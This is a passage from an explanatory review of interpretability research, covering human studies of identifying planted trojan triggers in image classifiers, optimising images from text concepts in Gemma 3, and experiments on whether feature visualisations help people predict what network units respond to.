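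The human and CLIP scores were calculated differently. A person saw ten images together and gave one answer, which was right or wrong. For most methods, CLIP scored each image separately, so it could not use what the ten images had in common, and the researchers averaged its confidence in the correct answer. If CLIP had put 30 per cent on the fork and 10 per cent on each foil, its top answer would have been correct, but it would have scored only 0.3. The researchers could instead have combined CLIP's scores across the images and taken the top answer. The size of the gap between people and CLIP is therefore uncertain, although CLIP's average was so close to chance as to suggest that much of the gap is real.

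They also tried to automatically describe images that SNAFUE had found in other experiments. One model captioned each picture, and ChatGPT 3.5 looked for a common theme in the captions. This worked for sets showing cats or children. ChatGPT found no theme in a set that shared stripes and bars, presumably because the captions named the objects but not the pattern. CLIP dates from 2021 and this version of ChatGPT could read only the captions, so neither result is a good guide to how well current vision-language models would do.

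### A competition to beat 49 per cent

From September 2023 to March 2024, the researchers ran a public competition on the same network as part of SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Entrants submitted their code and ten images or captions for each of the 12 trojans. The organisers showed the images or captions to 100 people in the same eight-option format. The score to beat was the combined group's 49 per cent.

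MIT CSAIL's results page, *Challenges and Prizes*, lists four successful entries. Yun and colleagues came first and set a record. They retrained an image generator to make patches, as Casper and colleagues had done, but added a penalty for patches that resembled the target class. They also used differences between the trojaned network and a clean one to decide which patches to keep.

Moore and colleagues came second with a method called FEUD. It optimises a patch, has a model describe it in words, and then uses an image generator to redraw it with the description as a guide. Reese and colleagues report the method's scores for each trigger. The scores average about 45 per cent, or 0.37 after correction for guessing, so only the winning entry can have beaten the old record.

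FEUD averaged 59 per cent on patches and 63 per cent on natural objects, but 12.5 per cent on styles, which is chance level. For the clownfish, FEUD's written description was of a clownfish in the water, and 92 per cent of people chose correctly. For the jaguar style, the description was of a dog standing in the grass with a toy. The wrong label for that trigger was "vizsla", a breed of dog. FEUD seems to have found the dog, which the output really does respond to, but participants had to choose from eight options selected with the jaguar in mind. FEUD includes a penalty against this kind of result, but it evidently didn't always work.

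Tagade and Rumbelow, who came fourth, had the same difficulty. Their method, Prototype Generation, uses only weak image priors to avoid details that look sensible but don't come from the network. They found that maximising the class score tended to bring out the class's ordinary features and hide the trojan. They changed the objective to cosine similarity and rewarded variety among the images, but the tendency remained.

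The third entry, by Angus Nicolson, used no images at all. His method, TextCAVs, produces a list of words. It learns a linear map from CLIP's representation of text into the activation space of the classifier, which gives a concept vector $v_c$ for any word $c$. If $h$ stands for the activations of a layer and $f_k$ for the score of class $k$, the sensitivity of the class to the word is

$$S_{c,k} = \nabla_h f_k \cdot v_c,$$

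the rate at which the class score rises as the activations move towards the concept. A language model supplied a long list of candidate words. Nicolson computed the sensitivities in both the trojaned network and an ordinary one, and kept the five words whose sensitivity differed most. This avoids the problem of the dog and the jaguar, because both networks associate vizslas with dogs and the subtraction removes what they share.

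Entrants knew the 12 triggers while developing their methods, so the competition isn't a clean test of how these methods would do on new trojans. Someone who knows the answer is a strawberry can keep adjusting the settings until strawberries appear, perhaps without meaning to. The organisers required reproducible code, which rules out fabricated images but not this kind of tuning.

### Four secret triggers

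The second part of the competition dealt with this problem. The network contained four more trojans, all triggered by natural objects, and the organisers kept the triggers secret. Teams had to name them without any options, could use any means they liked, and had one guess per trigger. The spoon changed the label to "lawn mower", the carrot to "drum", the chair to "coho salmon" and the potted plant to "punching bag". Casper and colleagues report the guesses of five teams:

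| Team and method | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues, retrained generator | wooden spoon | carrot | chair | flowerpot | 4 |
| Nicolson, TextCAVs | spoon | carrot | chair | potted plant | 4 |
| Moore and colleagues, FEUD | spoon | **basket** | chair | potted plant | 3 |
| Tagade and Rumbelow, Prototype Generation | spoon | carrot | chair | **Christmas tree** | 3 |
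| Hieu Minh Nguyen, SNAFUE | spoon | **barrel** | **white dog** | **boxing gloves** | 1 |

The misses are in bold. Fifteen of the 20 guesses were correct, which is impressive for free naming. All five teams found the spoon, and four found the chair. The chair changed the label in only 17.6 per cent of test photographs, the lowest rate of all 16 trojans, so people can identify a trigger even when the network has learned it rather weakly.

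Some of the wrong answers are also understandable. A barrel looks like a drum, and boxing gloves are used with a punching bag, so Nguyen may have found ordinary features of the wrong label instead of the trigger. The grading also involved some judgement. The organisers accepted "flowerpot" for a potted plant but rejected "Christmas tree", although a Christmas tree is also a plant and often stands in a pot. Yun and colleagues would have had three correct answers under a stricter rule, and Tagade and Rumbelow would have had four under a looser one.

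This task was very different from the survey. The guessers had built the methods, had access to the network, and knew that every answer was a natural object. If they suspected a spoon, they could test the guess by running photographs of spoons through the network. Their success shows that experts can find a hidden trigger with these tools, which matters more for debugging than whether a stranger can recognise the trigger in ten pictures. But it is not evidence that the images alone were enough.

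The difference may help explain why TextCAVs came only third in the survey but found all four secret triggers. The secret triggers also included no patches or styles, and a list of words presumably conveys "carrot" better than it conveys the look of elephant skin. SNAFUE scored 77 per cent on natural objects in the 2023 survey but found only one of the four secret triggers. When people choose from eight options, an image that only hints at the trigger can be enough, because they can rule out the wrong ones.

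Both teams that found all four planted concepts compared the trojaned network with an ordinary one. This was reasonable, since the rules allowed any method, and someone who receives a modified version of a public network could do the same. But many networks have no clean version, which would make it much harder to separate a planted concept from a class's own features.

### From planted triggers to natural ones

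Casper and colleagues caution that they tested only a small number of trojans and that the scores may depend on details of the survey, including its multiple-choice format. They also point out that planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong association between trigger and label, so finding one may be much easier than finding a fault that a network developed in ordinary training.

This last point probably holds for patches that work 95 per cent of the time, but the four natural objects in the survey are closer to ordinary associations. They worked less than half the time, and the researchers compare the fork's link to "cicada" with the link between forks and food that any network trained on ImageNet learns. With the two generator methods and SNAFUE, people still identified these objects more often than the patches. The strength of an association is evidently not the only thing that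 makes it easy to find. Having a single familiar object with a name as the trigger may matter as much.

Faults that arise in ordinary training need not be like that. Reese and colleagues call them "natural trojans", such as when a network learns to associate cows with grassy backgrounds. Grass has a name, but it is more like a texture than an object, and the results for style triggers suggest that people would find it hard to pick out. Grass also belongs in pictures of cows, so someone who saw it in a visualisation of "cow" might not realise that it was the fault, whereas a fork in an image of a cicada looks out of place.

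Failure is also difficult to interpret. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether a method that fails their test should count as useless, and they had to adapt some methods to triggers those methods were not designed for. TABOR's developers, for instance, had recovered triggers of a few pixels but had trouble with larger ones. Even when the researchers added the four patch triggers to SNAFUE's collection of pictures, the method put the correct one among its ten choices in only two cases.

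## Can a concept taken from text be recognised in an image optimised to match it?

Researchers have to retrain a network to plant a trojan, so they test a network they have altered. Researchers can also know the hidden concept in advance by starting with a word. Wybitul and colleagues gave words to an unmodified model, recorded the activations each word produced, and optimised an image for each word to produce similar activations. They argue that if a different model can name the word from the image, the first model must represent the word and its picture in similar ways.

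The main model studied, Gemma 3 4B, consists of a vision encoder and a language model. The encoder divides an image into 4,096 patches and computes a vector for each. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), averaging neighbouring patches then reduces these to 256 vectors, and a linear map converts them to the size the language model uses. Text is also represented as vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word), and the language model receives the image and text vectors in a single sequence. Its 34 layers update all these vectors in turn. At any layer, the vectors for "giraffe" and for a picture of a giraffe are therefore in the same activation space, so researchers can check whether they point in similar directions.

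Wybitul and colleagues report such agreement from layer 1, whereas earlier studies had mostly found it deeper in the networks. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025), for example, compared separate vision and language models and found that agreement peaked in the middle to late layers of both.

### From a word to an image

The concept vector for "Jupiter" is the word's activation minus the average activation for 100 baseline words, such as "gondola" and "justice". The researchers formatted each word as a user's message and averaged the activations over only the word's tokens, because the early layers have not yet passed much information about the word to later positions. Without the subtraction, a large component shared by all words would dominate the cosine similarity and obscure differences in meaning.

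The 256 vectors of an image also had to become one. From each patch vector $p_i$ the researchers subtracted the mean patch vector $b$ of a plain grey image, and then they took a weighted average:

$$r(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,(p_i-b),\qquad \alpha_i\propto \exp\!\left(\frac{s_i+\log g_i}{\tau}\right).$$

Here $s_i$ is the cosine similarity between the patch and the concept vector, and $g_i$ is larger for patches near the centre, which encourages a single central object instead of scattered fragments. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the average favours patches with higher similarity. At layers 1, 5 and 30, $\tau$ was 0.005, so a patch with a similarity 0.02 higher than another got about 55 times the weight. At layers 10 to 25, $\tau$ was 0.5, and the same difference gave it only 4 per cent more weight.

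The optimiser then changes the image to increase the cosine similarity between $r(x)$ and the concept vector. To keep it from producing noise-like patterns, Wybitul and colleagues used direct ascent synthesis, a method that Fort and Whitaker (2025) had introduced in *Direct Ascent Synthesis* for making images with CLIP. The optimiser adjusts a set of components $c_r$, each a small image of $r$ by $r$ pixels, and the method enlarges them to full size and adds them up:

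$$x=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh\Big(\sum_{r}\mathrm{upscale}(c_r)\Big).$$

The $\tanh$ keeps every pixel within the valid range. In the Gemma experiments, $r$ ran from 8 to 448 in steps of 20, giving 23 components and about 4.8 million adjustable numbers, eight times as many as the image has. Like the frequency-space parameterisation, this one can produce almost any image and changes only the path the optimiser takes. One number in the coarsest component affects a block of about 56 by 56 pixels, and its gradient sums the effects over the whole block, so broad shapes change much faster than fine detail. Each run took 600 steps, with random shifts of up to 56 pixels and random noise.

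Fort and Whitaker found that the result depended heavily on how they optimised the image. When they optimised the pixels directly against CLIP, they got the usual adversarial patterns. Random shifts, noise and several CLIP models used together gave the image some structure, but it became a coherent picture only when they added components at many resolutions.

### What GPT-5 recognised

The full list has 105 concepts in 14 categories. Wybitul and colleagues made images for every concept at layers 1, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. They collected ten one-word answers from GPT-5 for each image and each form of the question, and used GPT-5-mini to grade them. The table gives approximate percentages of correct answers for layers 1, 5 and 10, where accuracy was highest for most categories.

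| Category | With category hint | Without hint |
|---|---|---|
| Seasons | 50–75 | almost none |
| Animals | 40–50, slightly more at layer 1 | 45 at layers 1 and 5 |
| Activities | 40–50 | 15 at layer 1, 30 at layer 10 |
| Emotions | 30–60 | almost none |
| Physical objects | about 25 | 25 at layers 1 and 5, 40 at layer 10 |
| Cities | about 25 | 15 at layers 5 and 10 |
| Celebrations | 25–30 | almost none |
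| School subjects, sports, sensory words, emotional people ("angry person") | about 25 | almost none |
| Famous people, nationalities, language-model tasks ("translating") | near 0 | almost none |

At layers 15 and 20, scores fell to nearly zero in almost every category. At layers 25 and 30, scores with hints recovered to between 15 and 25 per cent for animals, celebrations and cities, but stayed at zero for most other categories.

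Only animals were reliably recognisable without a hint. Wybitul and colleagues think the other images contain the right content but are not clear enough for an unguided guess. The wording of the question may also be partly responsible. "What is in the image?" prompts people to name a thing, which suits a giraffe better than sleeping or philosophy. Shown a good picture of autumn, a person might well say "leaves", and the grader would mark that wrong. But the wording can't be the whole explanation, because objects are things too, and they still did worse than animals at layers 1 and 5.

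In a few places the hint seems to have made the task harder. Without the hint, accuracy was 35 to 40 per cent for animals at layers 25 and 30. For objects at layer 10, it was 40 per cent without the hint and about 25 per cent with it. Wybitul and colleagues do not comment on this. Each category has ten concepts, so the difference amounts to one or two images. It may be a side effect of the wording. For instance, GPT-5 might read out a written word when asked what is in the image but look for an object when asked for one.

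### How much could GPT-5 have got by guessing?

Whether chance is negligible even with hints, as Wybitul and colleagues argue, depends less on the number of possible answers than on how often the guesser's favourite answers are on the list. If a guesser who ignores the image gives answer $a$ with probability $q(a)$, and each of a category's $K$ concepts has a different correct answer, the chance level is

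$$c=\frac1K\sum_{a\,\in\,\text{list}} q(a)\;\le\;\frac1K.$$

For the ten animals, $c$ can't exceed 10 per cent, however predictable the guesser is. If GPT-5 had made ten independent guesses, each with a 10 per cent chance of being right, it would have got five or more right about once in 600 attempts. This objection therefore doesn't undermine the results for animals or activities.

The objection is serious for seasons because the list contains all four answers. The chance score is therefore 25 per cent, even for someone who answers "autumn" every time. Correcting for guessing turns a score of 70 per cent into 0.6 and 50 per cent into 0.33.

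There are also only four season images per layer. If GPT-5 had guessed at random, it would have got at least two of the four right 26 per cent of the time, and at least three right 5 per cent of the time. A score of 50 per cent at a single layer is therefore weak evidence. Luck is less plausible when layers 1, 5 and 10 are combined, since random guessing would get seven or more of the 12 images right only about 1.4 per cent of the time. So the images probably contain some information about the season, but it may not be much. With four options, an orange tint could be enough for "autumn" and a pale blue one for "winter". That would still be a real link between the word and a colour, but a much weaker result than a picture of autumn.

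Cities are a less obvious case. The list contains only New York, San Francisco, Paris, Rome and London, so a guesser who always said "Paris" would score 20 per cent. The measured score was about 25 per cent. Repeating one answer would also score at most 20 per cent on emotions, and a model might plausibly answer "fear" to any strange, distorted picture. Wybitul and colleagues report no control with blank or mismatched images, so it is unknown whether GPT-5 defaults to such answers with these images.

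A blank control is easy to run on a model, because models often answer even without an image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 and other models questions about images they hadn't supplied. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60 per cent of the time. Four models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their usual accuracy on six standard benchmarks without the images. A question like "What animal is in the image?" contains far fewer clues than a typical benchmark question, so that accuracy figure doesn't carry over to it, but the readiness to answer probably does. Asadi and colleagues also found that models scored lower when told to guess than when the prompt implied that an image was present. A control for GPT-5 should therefore keep the original question, because telling the model that the image is missing could make $c$ look too low.

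### Written words in the images

Wybitul and colleagues found that, from layer 1 onwards, some of the optimised images contain writing that names or describes the concept, either in place of a picture or alongside one. They did not count these images, but they say that correct guesses of objects and cities without a hint often involved writing. A correct answer of "camera" may therefore mean that GPT-5 read the word.

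Fort and Whitaker had the same problem with CLIP, so it isn't specific to Gemma. They dealt with it by also optimising the image to be unlike the phrase "Optical Character Recognition". Wybitul and colleagues' loss has no such term. Image encoders trained on captions seem to learn to recognise written words as a by-product. Vennam, Singh and colleagues found evidence in *Emergence of Text Semantics in CLIP Image Encoders* that CLIP's image representations have a subspace for the meaning of written words, regardless of font. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) used images of colour words printed in coloured ink, such as "RED" in blue, and found that the word had a stronger and more distinct direction in CLIP's representation than the ink colour. Optimising an image to match the vector for "red" might therefore produce the written word more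 readily than the colour.

An image with "camera" written on it is fair evidence that Gemma represents images and text in a related way, because the optimiser started from grey pixels and could only get the letters from the model. But the same image fails to show that the vector for "camera" leads to what a camera looks like, and it still counts as a success under the rubric. Scoring pictures and writing separately would show how much of each there was. Writing can't explain all the results. If the optimiser could write any word, no category would fail, but the images for "Cleopatra", "Czech" and "translating" belong to categories that scored almost nothing.

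### Do text and images align from layer 1?

Wybitul and colleagues conclude that, for many concepts, Gemma's representations of text and images "meaningfully align" from the first layer. They treat their scores as a lower bound, since a bad image may mean only that the optimisation failed.

They also ran a test without an optimiser or a guesser, measuring how similar 100 photographs of apples, 100 of oranges and 100 images of white noise were to the vectors for "apple" and "orange". In roughly the first 15 layers and in the last dozen, each word's vector was more similar to photographs of its own fruit than to those of the other. The test covers only two concepts, but its result makes it unlikely that the images from the early layers are merely artefacts of the optimisation.

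Still, by layer 1 of the language model, an image has already passed through a complete vision encoder with about 400 million parameters. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google trained this encoder with a variation of CLIP's objective, which rewards matching images with their captions, and then kept it frozen. So Wybitul and colleagues' claim that Gemma was never explicitly trained to align text with images is true of the training that joined the encoder to the language model, but not of the encoder's own training.

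Caption training is not the whole explanation either. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) connected frozen language models to several frozen vision encoders by training only a small network between them. For each image patch, they looked up the most similar vectors in a large collection taken from captions and asked GPT-5 whether the corresponding words fitted the patch. Across the 15 models they studied, 68 per cent of patches had a fitting description, and in most of their own models the proportion was already high at the input layer. This was also true with DINOv2, which was originally trained without text. Training the small network on captions was evidently enough to align DINOv2's output with the language model.

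Krojer and colleagues cite the Gemma result as support for their own, but they also found that image vectors at the input were usually most similar to text vectors from the middle of the language model, around layers 8 to 16, rather than from the same layer. Wybitul and colleagues always compared an image with a word at the same layer, but a concept vector from layer 10 might be a better target for the image's activations at layer 1 than the vector from layer 1.

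"Alignment" can also mean different things. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) trained a small adapter between a vision encoder and GLM-5.2, a language model with 743 billion parameters. A linear classifier could separate the main object from the background at the adapter's output, and the language model's 78 layers improved on this very little. But the average image vector and the average text vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.02 at the adapter's output, so by this measure they were not aligned at the start. The similarity rose to 0.46 by layer 12 and 0.91 by layer 77. Wybitul and colleagues' result can still hold, because they subtract an average from each side before comparing them. They measure whether "giraffe" differs from other words in the same direction as a giraffe picture differs from a grey one, which can be true even when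 the image and text vectors are far apart.

The strongest evidence against a shared code comes from another model, LLaVA-Next. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) tried to change how it described an image by adding vectors to the image tokens. A vector computed from pictures of pizza could turn a description of hay bales on a farm into one of a picnic. Vectors computed from words worked no better than random ones. This suggests that a word's direction can be present in image tokens without the model using it to interpret them. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Rajaram and colleagues did not test Gemma, and adding a fixed vector is cruder than searching for a whole image. But the Gemma experiment did not test whether the directions affect what the model does.

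It is also unclear how much visual information the word vector contains. Wybitul and colleagues describe their test as recovering visual information from the representation of a textual concept. However, the gradient that shapes the image passes through the entire vision encoder, which has learned what giraffes look like from a vast number of photographs. The vector only has to point to the right concept and need not contain any visual detail. A recognisable giraffe shows that the two parts of the model represent "giraffe" in the same place, but the long neck and brown patches could have come entirely from the encoder.

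### Why the middle layers failed

The collapse at layers 15 and 20 matches the fruit experiment. At about layers 15 to 22, both "apple" and "orange" were more similar to white noise than to any of the photographs, so raising cosine similarity there would probably not move the image towards a picture of fruit.

Wybitul and colleagues ran two further experiments with animal concepts to find the cause of the collapse. They repeated the test on InternVL 3 8B, another vision-language model, and found no collapse, so the collapse isn't a general property of such models. They also replaced the weighted average of patches with a plain average. The collapse remained, so they concluded that their weighting was not responsible.

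This second experiment is less informative than it seems, because at layers 15 and 20 the weighted average was already close to a plain one for much of the run. The temperature there was 0.5, which gives patches with different similarities almost equal weight. Consistent with this, switching to a plain average lowered the score at layer 1 from over 50 to 35 per cent but made little difference elsewhere. In the fruit experiment, when the researchers compared each word with only the most similar patch of each photograph, the right fruit matched best even in the middle layers. This suggests that the information survives in single patches and gets lost when they are averaged. A better test would use the low temperature of layer 1 at layers 15 and 20 to show whether averaging causes the collapse, but Wybitul and colleagues report no such run.

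The similarity measure may also be at fault. Krojer and colleagues found comparable dips in three of the models they studied. In November 2026 they traced the dips to a few text vectors that were the nearest match for most image patches, whatever the patches showed. Rescaling every dimension of the activation space removed the dips. They didn't test Gemma, but the same correction would be easy to try on it.

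### What changes when the guesser is a model

A second model can show whether an image works only on Gemma, and an earlier experiment suggests that the second model's answers are also some guide to human ones. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) optimised images to produce the same activations in a network as a given photograph, then asked people to sort the images into 16 categories. When the images matched activations at the latest stages of standard networks, people did little better than chance, although the network itself still classified the images correctly. Other networks mostly failed on these images too. Across 219 stages of different networks, how well people recognised the images correlated strongly with how well other networks did.

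This is encouraging for using models as guessers, but a correlation doesn't show that people and models score the same. Feather and colleagues averaged over many image classifiers, none of which resembled GPT-5. Some adversarial patterns also transfer between models, and Fort and Whitaker mention that researchers have constructed adversarial images that work on GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. GPT-5 could therefore in principle name an animal from a pattern that a person wouldn't recognise.

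Wybitul and colleagues list as their most critical limitation that GPT-5 recognises many images that people would not easily recognise. They accept this because they wanted to test for alignment, and they say a tool for showing people what a model represents would have to meet a higher standard. But the limitation weakens their claim that more than half of the animal images at layer 1 "depict recognisable features", unless "recognisable" means recognisable to GPT-5.

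A model's score cannot be converted into a human one at a fixed rate. *Semantic Apertures* (Vadaei, Shirian and Sabokrou, 2026) tested people and two recent models on pictures of a fogged mirror with a clearer patch in the shape of an object, through which an unrelated scene was visible. All had to name the object from the same ten options. On 498 images, people were right 69.9 per cent of the time, Gemini 3.8 Flash 79.3 per cent and GPT-6 Luna 51.6 per cent. The choice of model can therefore move a score by almost 28 points and decide whether it is above or below the human one, although these images were not feature visualisations. The Gemma results come from a single guesser, so they may also depend on that choice.

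Wybitul and colleagues' results also depend on a single grader, GPT-5-mini, and they report no check of its grades against human judgements, though one-word answers leave a grader less room for error than free descriptions do. Krojer and colleagues compared their GPT-5 judge with human annotations on 1,020 cases and found substantial agreement (a kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Rajaram and colleagues also checked their model judge against people.

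As of December 2026, no published study appears to have asked people to guess the concepts behind images like these. In *MIMIC*, Jain and Stergiou (2025) also optimised images using the internals of vision-language models, with target words such as "macaw" and "hourglass", but scored them only with automatic measures of image quality and similarity to the text. The nearest human test is in *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* (2025), which reconstructed private training photographs of faces and dogs from such models. People compared the reconstructions with the originals, which a blind guesser could not do, and judged that 53 to 61 per cent showed the same individual or breed.

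## Do optimised images help people predict what a feature responds to?

Most units inside a network have no known correct answer to check people's guesses against, as planted triggers and concept words do. Experimenters can test these units with the matching task, in which people study reference images and then predict which of two query images activates the unit more.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, uses the same idea to define how useful an explanation is:

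$$\text{utility}=P(\text{correct}\mid\text{with explanation})-P(\text{correct}\mid\text{without explanation}).$$

By this definition, an optimised image has no utility if people predict just as well without it, however clear it looks, and negative utility if it misleads them.

### Optimised images against photographs

Borowski and colleagues were the first to run such a test on units in the middle of a network. Ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 channels of GoogLeNet. In two of the three conditions, they saw nine reference images that activated the channel strongly on one side of the screen and nine that activated it very weakly on the other. The references were photographs in one condition and optimised images, made with Olah and colleagues' 2017 method, in the other. The third condition had no references. The two query images were always photographs, one from each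 extreme of the channel's activation.

People chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with optimised images, 92 per cent with photographs, and about half the time with no references. The researchers had included the photographs only as a baseline and were surprised by the result. Photographs also made people more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster on the trials they got right.

Borowski and colleagues then ran a second laboratory experiment. In 2021, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the comparison online, with 130 people for each kind of reference. The scores corrected for guessing are in brackets.

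| Experiment | People | Optimised images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First laboratory experiment | 10 | 82% (0.64) | 92% (0.84) |
| Second laboratory experiment, same layout | 23 | 72% (0.44) | 91% (0.82) |
| Online repetition | 260 | 65% (0.30) | 84% (0.68) |

People predicted more accurately with photographs than with optimised images in every experiment. The gap grew from 10 percentage points to 19, mostly because accuracy with optimised images was lower in the later experiments. Those experiments used different people and some different channels, so the reason isn't clear, but 82 per cent accuracy with optimised images looks more like the top of the range than a typical result.

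In the second experiment, 13 lay people did about as well as ten people who knew the field, with no significant difference between the groups. Participants also did about as well on random channels as on channels chosen because their visualisations looked interpretable. This counts against the suspicion that published visualisations seem informative only because researchers pick the best ones, although the comparison included just nine hand-picked channels.

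### Why photographs did better

One objection is that the comparison favours photographs, because the query images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a network behaves on natural inputs. They add that optimised images are supposed to show more precisely what a unit responds to, because they are free from the limits of natural images.

This is a fair reply, but the design favours photographs in another way. Suppose a unit responds to birds, and most photographs of birds also show branches. Someone who wrongly concludes from the reference photographs that the unit responds to branches will still tend to choose the right query image, because it probably shows a branch too. An optimised image showing only a bird's head would explain the unit more accurately, yet it could lead to a lower score.

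The optimised images also activated the unit more strongly than the photographs did, almost always by a factor of about ten. When Borowski and colleagues stopped the optimisation early, at the level of activation that photographs reach, the images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful. The optimised images that people can interpret therefore show what drives the unit far beyond its normal range, which may partly explain why people find it hard to relate these images to photographs.

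Someone who has a large collection of photographs and wants to know which ones activate a unit should look at the photographs before optimised images. This advice doesn't apply to features that are missing from the collection, such as most planted triggers. Optimised images are still informative, since people did much better with them than with nothing.

The results also differed widely between channels, which the averages don't show. For one channel, four of the ten people were right with optimised images and nine with photographs. For another, it was the other way round. Ten answers per channel is very few, but each kind of image may show some features better than the other.

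### Covering part of the picture

One way to avoid the problem with the branches is to use two copies of the same photograph as query images. Zimmermann and colleagues did this in 2021, covering a different part of each copy with a square whose sides were 40 per cent as long as the image's. They tried every position to find the one that lowered the channel's activation most and the one that lowered it least.

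The researchers recruited 323 people online, and two of the researchers also took the test as experts. The main analysis uses five groups of 50 online participants, who judged 18 channels of GoogLeNet. Optimised images raised accuracy by only 7 percentage points, from 60 per cent with no references to 67 per cent (68 in the paper's abstract).

Three groups saw other references: photographs, a mixture of photographs and optimised images, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the spot that activated the channel most. They scored between 66 and 67 per cent. People did significantly better with each kind of reference than with none, but optimised images had no significant advantage over the other kinds.

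Photographs lost the lead they had in the earlier test, as one would expect if that lead came partly from things like branches. But optimised images did not do better than photographs, even though they are supposed to isolate what causes a unit to respond. This is the experiment's most important result, because it tests the main argument for using optimised images instead of photographs.

However, the test may not have been able to show much difference. The two experts had designed the task and knew it thoroughly, but scored only 1 to 6 points above the online participants. The blurred photographs marked the part of the image that mattered, but they didn't help more than the others. A square of fixed size can't cover a feature precisely. The difference in activation between the two copies also varied a lot from trial to trial, and people tended to do better when it was large. If even a very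 good explanation would have produced a score of about 70 per cent, all four kinds of reference would have produced similar scores whatever their quality.

Scores depended more on the channel than on the kind of reference. People scored close to chance or just above it on most channels, much better on a few, and clearly below 50 per cent on one. A channel that was hard for one group was usually hard for the others, including the group without references.

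In *Feature Visualizations do not sufficiently explain hidden units of Artificial Neural Networks*, Wichmann, Brendel and Klein (2023) gave participants a different task, matching five sets of natural images. The researchers wanted to find an upper limit on how much optimised images can tell people about a unit, and they concluded that the images don't explain units sufficiently.

### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

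Borowski and colleagues' test and the covering experiment both used GoogLeNet, the network researchers had mostly used to develop the visualisation method. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues extended the original test to 767 units in nine networks, with more than 1,900 people. The networks had between 7 million and 89 million parameters, and their training sets ranged from one million to 400 million images. Researchers had some reason to hope that larger networks would be easier to understand, since a network with more units can use separate units for separate features.

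None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. With photographs as references, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for all nine networks. They did worse with optimised images in every network for which the researchers made them. The researchers made none for vision transformers, a newer type of network, because the one existing method included a step that they found hard to justify.

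Scores with optimised images also tended to be lower for networks that were better at classifying images. This could mean that the units of better classifiers are harder to understand, but the visualisation method could also be the cause. Its settings had been tuned mostly on GoogLeNet, and Zimmermann and colleagues could adjust only the most important ones for each network.

One comparison supports the second explanation. People did significantly better with optimised images from a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than with those from an ordinary ResNet-50. With photographs, most differences between networks were not significant. So the special training probably led to cleaner optimised images, not simpler units. Even for this network, photographs were far more helpful than optimised images.

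The most damaging result came from a slightly harder test. For two of the networks, the researchers replaced the most extreme query photographs with ones from the 99th percentile of the unit's activation, which still activate the unit more than about 99% of photographs do. Accuracy fell almost to chance when the references were optimised images. It also dropped sharply when the references were photographs, and dropped further at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

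The test might be unfair if a unit responded to one thing in the few photographs that activated it most and to something else in the rest. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for signs of this, but found that the activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly. The optimised images therefore seem to have helped people with only a tiny fraction of photographs.

### A newer method helps more

These experiments tested the 2017 method or close variants, so they can't show what optimised images in general can do. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* compares that method with MACO, which keeps the strength of each spatial frequency at its average in real photographs. The analysis covers 174 people, who saw images from the 2017 method, images from one of two versions of MACO, or no visualisations. Each participant judged 19 classes in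 each of three networks.

The researchers used the task with covered photographs but had to change it after a pilot with 42 people, in which even those who saw no visualisation were right 83 per cent of the time. The square meant to have little effect was often on the background, which made the answer obvious. In the main experiment, they put this square on another object in the photograph or on a different part of the same object.

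They report the results as differences in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of a correct answer. The third column shows what each difference means for someone who is right 60 per cent of the time without help.

| Visualisation | Log-odds compared with none | Accuracy if 60% without help |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | +0.26 | 66% |
| MACO with transparency mask | +0.69 | 75% |
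| MACO without mask | +0.92 | 79% |

The mask fades out the parts of the image that mattered less during the optimisation. Both versions of MACO were significantly better than no visualisation and better than the 2017 method. The 2017 method was not significantly better than no visualisation, but this is weak evidence that it has no effect. The rise from 60 to 66 per cent is almost exactly what Zimmermann and colleagues found with the same method in 2021, and the MACO experiment had fewer people in each group.

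This changes the older picture by showing that a better optimisation method can lead to better predictions. But all the units were output units for classes such as "peacock", "broccoli" and "hot dog". Someone who recognises a peacock in the visualisation only has to choose the copy in which the peacock is still visible. The task is then close to naming the class, and the result may not hold for inner units that respond to something without a name. The experiment also had no group that saw photographs. A few photographs of peacocks would presumably have worked very well, so it is still unclear whether MACO visualisations work as well as photographs.

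### Replacing people with a similarity measure

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units on people would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They published their data so that others could develop automatic substitutes for human tests.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, replaced the participant with a rule that selects the query image most similar to any one of the nine reference photographs. They measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares how an image classifier responds to two pictures. The rule's agreement with human choices reached 0.71 in the early layers of a ResNet-50, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and was lower in later layers.

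They also used LPIPS to compare single units with directions found by grouping similar activations. The photographs that most activated a direction resembled one another more than those that most activated a unit. This fits the idea that directions are better candidates for features than units. However, the comparison was mainly in one early layer of a network trained on tiny images, and they did not ask people to judge the directions.

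Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, got much closer to the human results. Let $E^+$ be the strongly activating references, $E^-$ the weakly activating ones, and $s(q,E)$ the average similarity between a query image $q$ and the images in a set $E$. For each query, they calculate how much more it resembles the strong references than the weak ones:

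$$\Delta(q)=s(q,E^+)-s(q,E^-).$$

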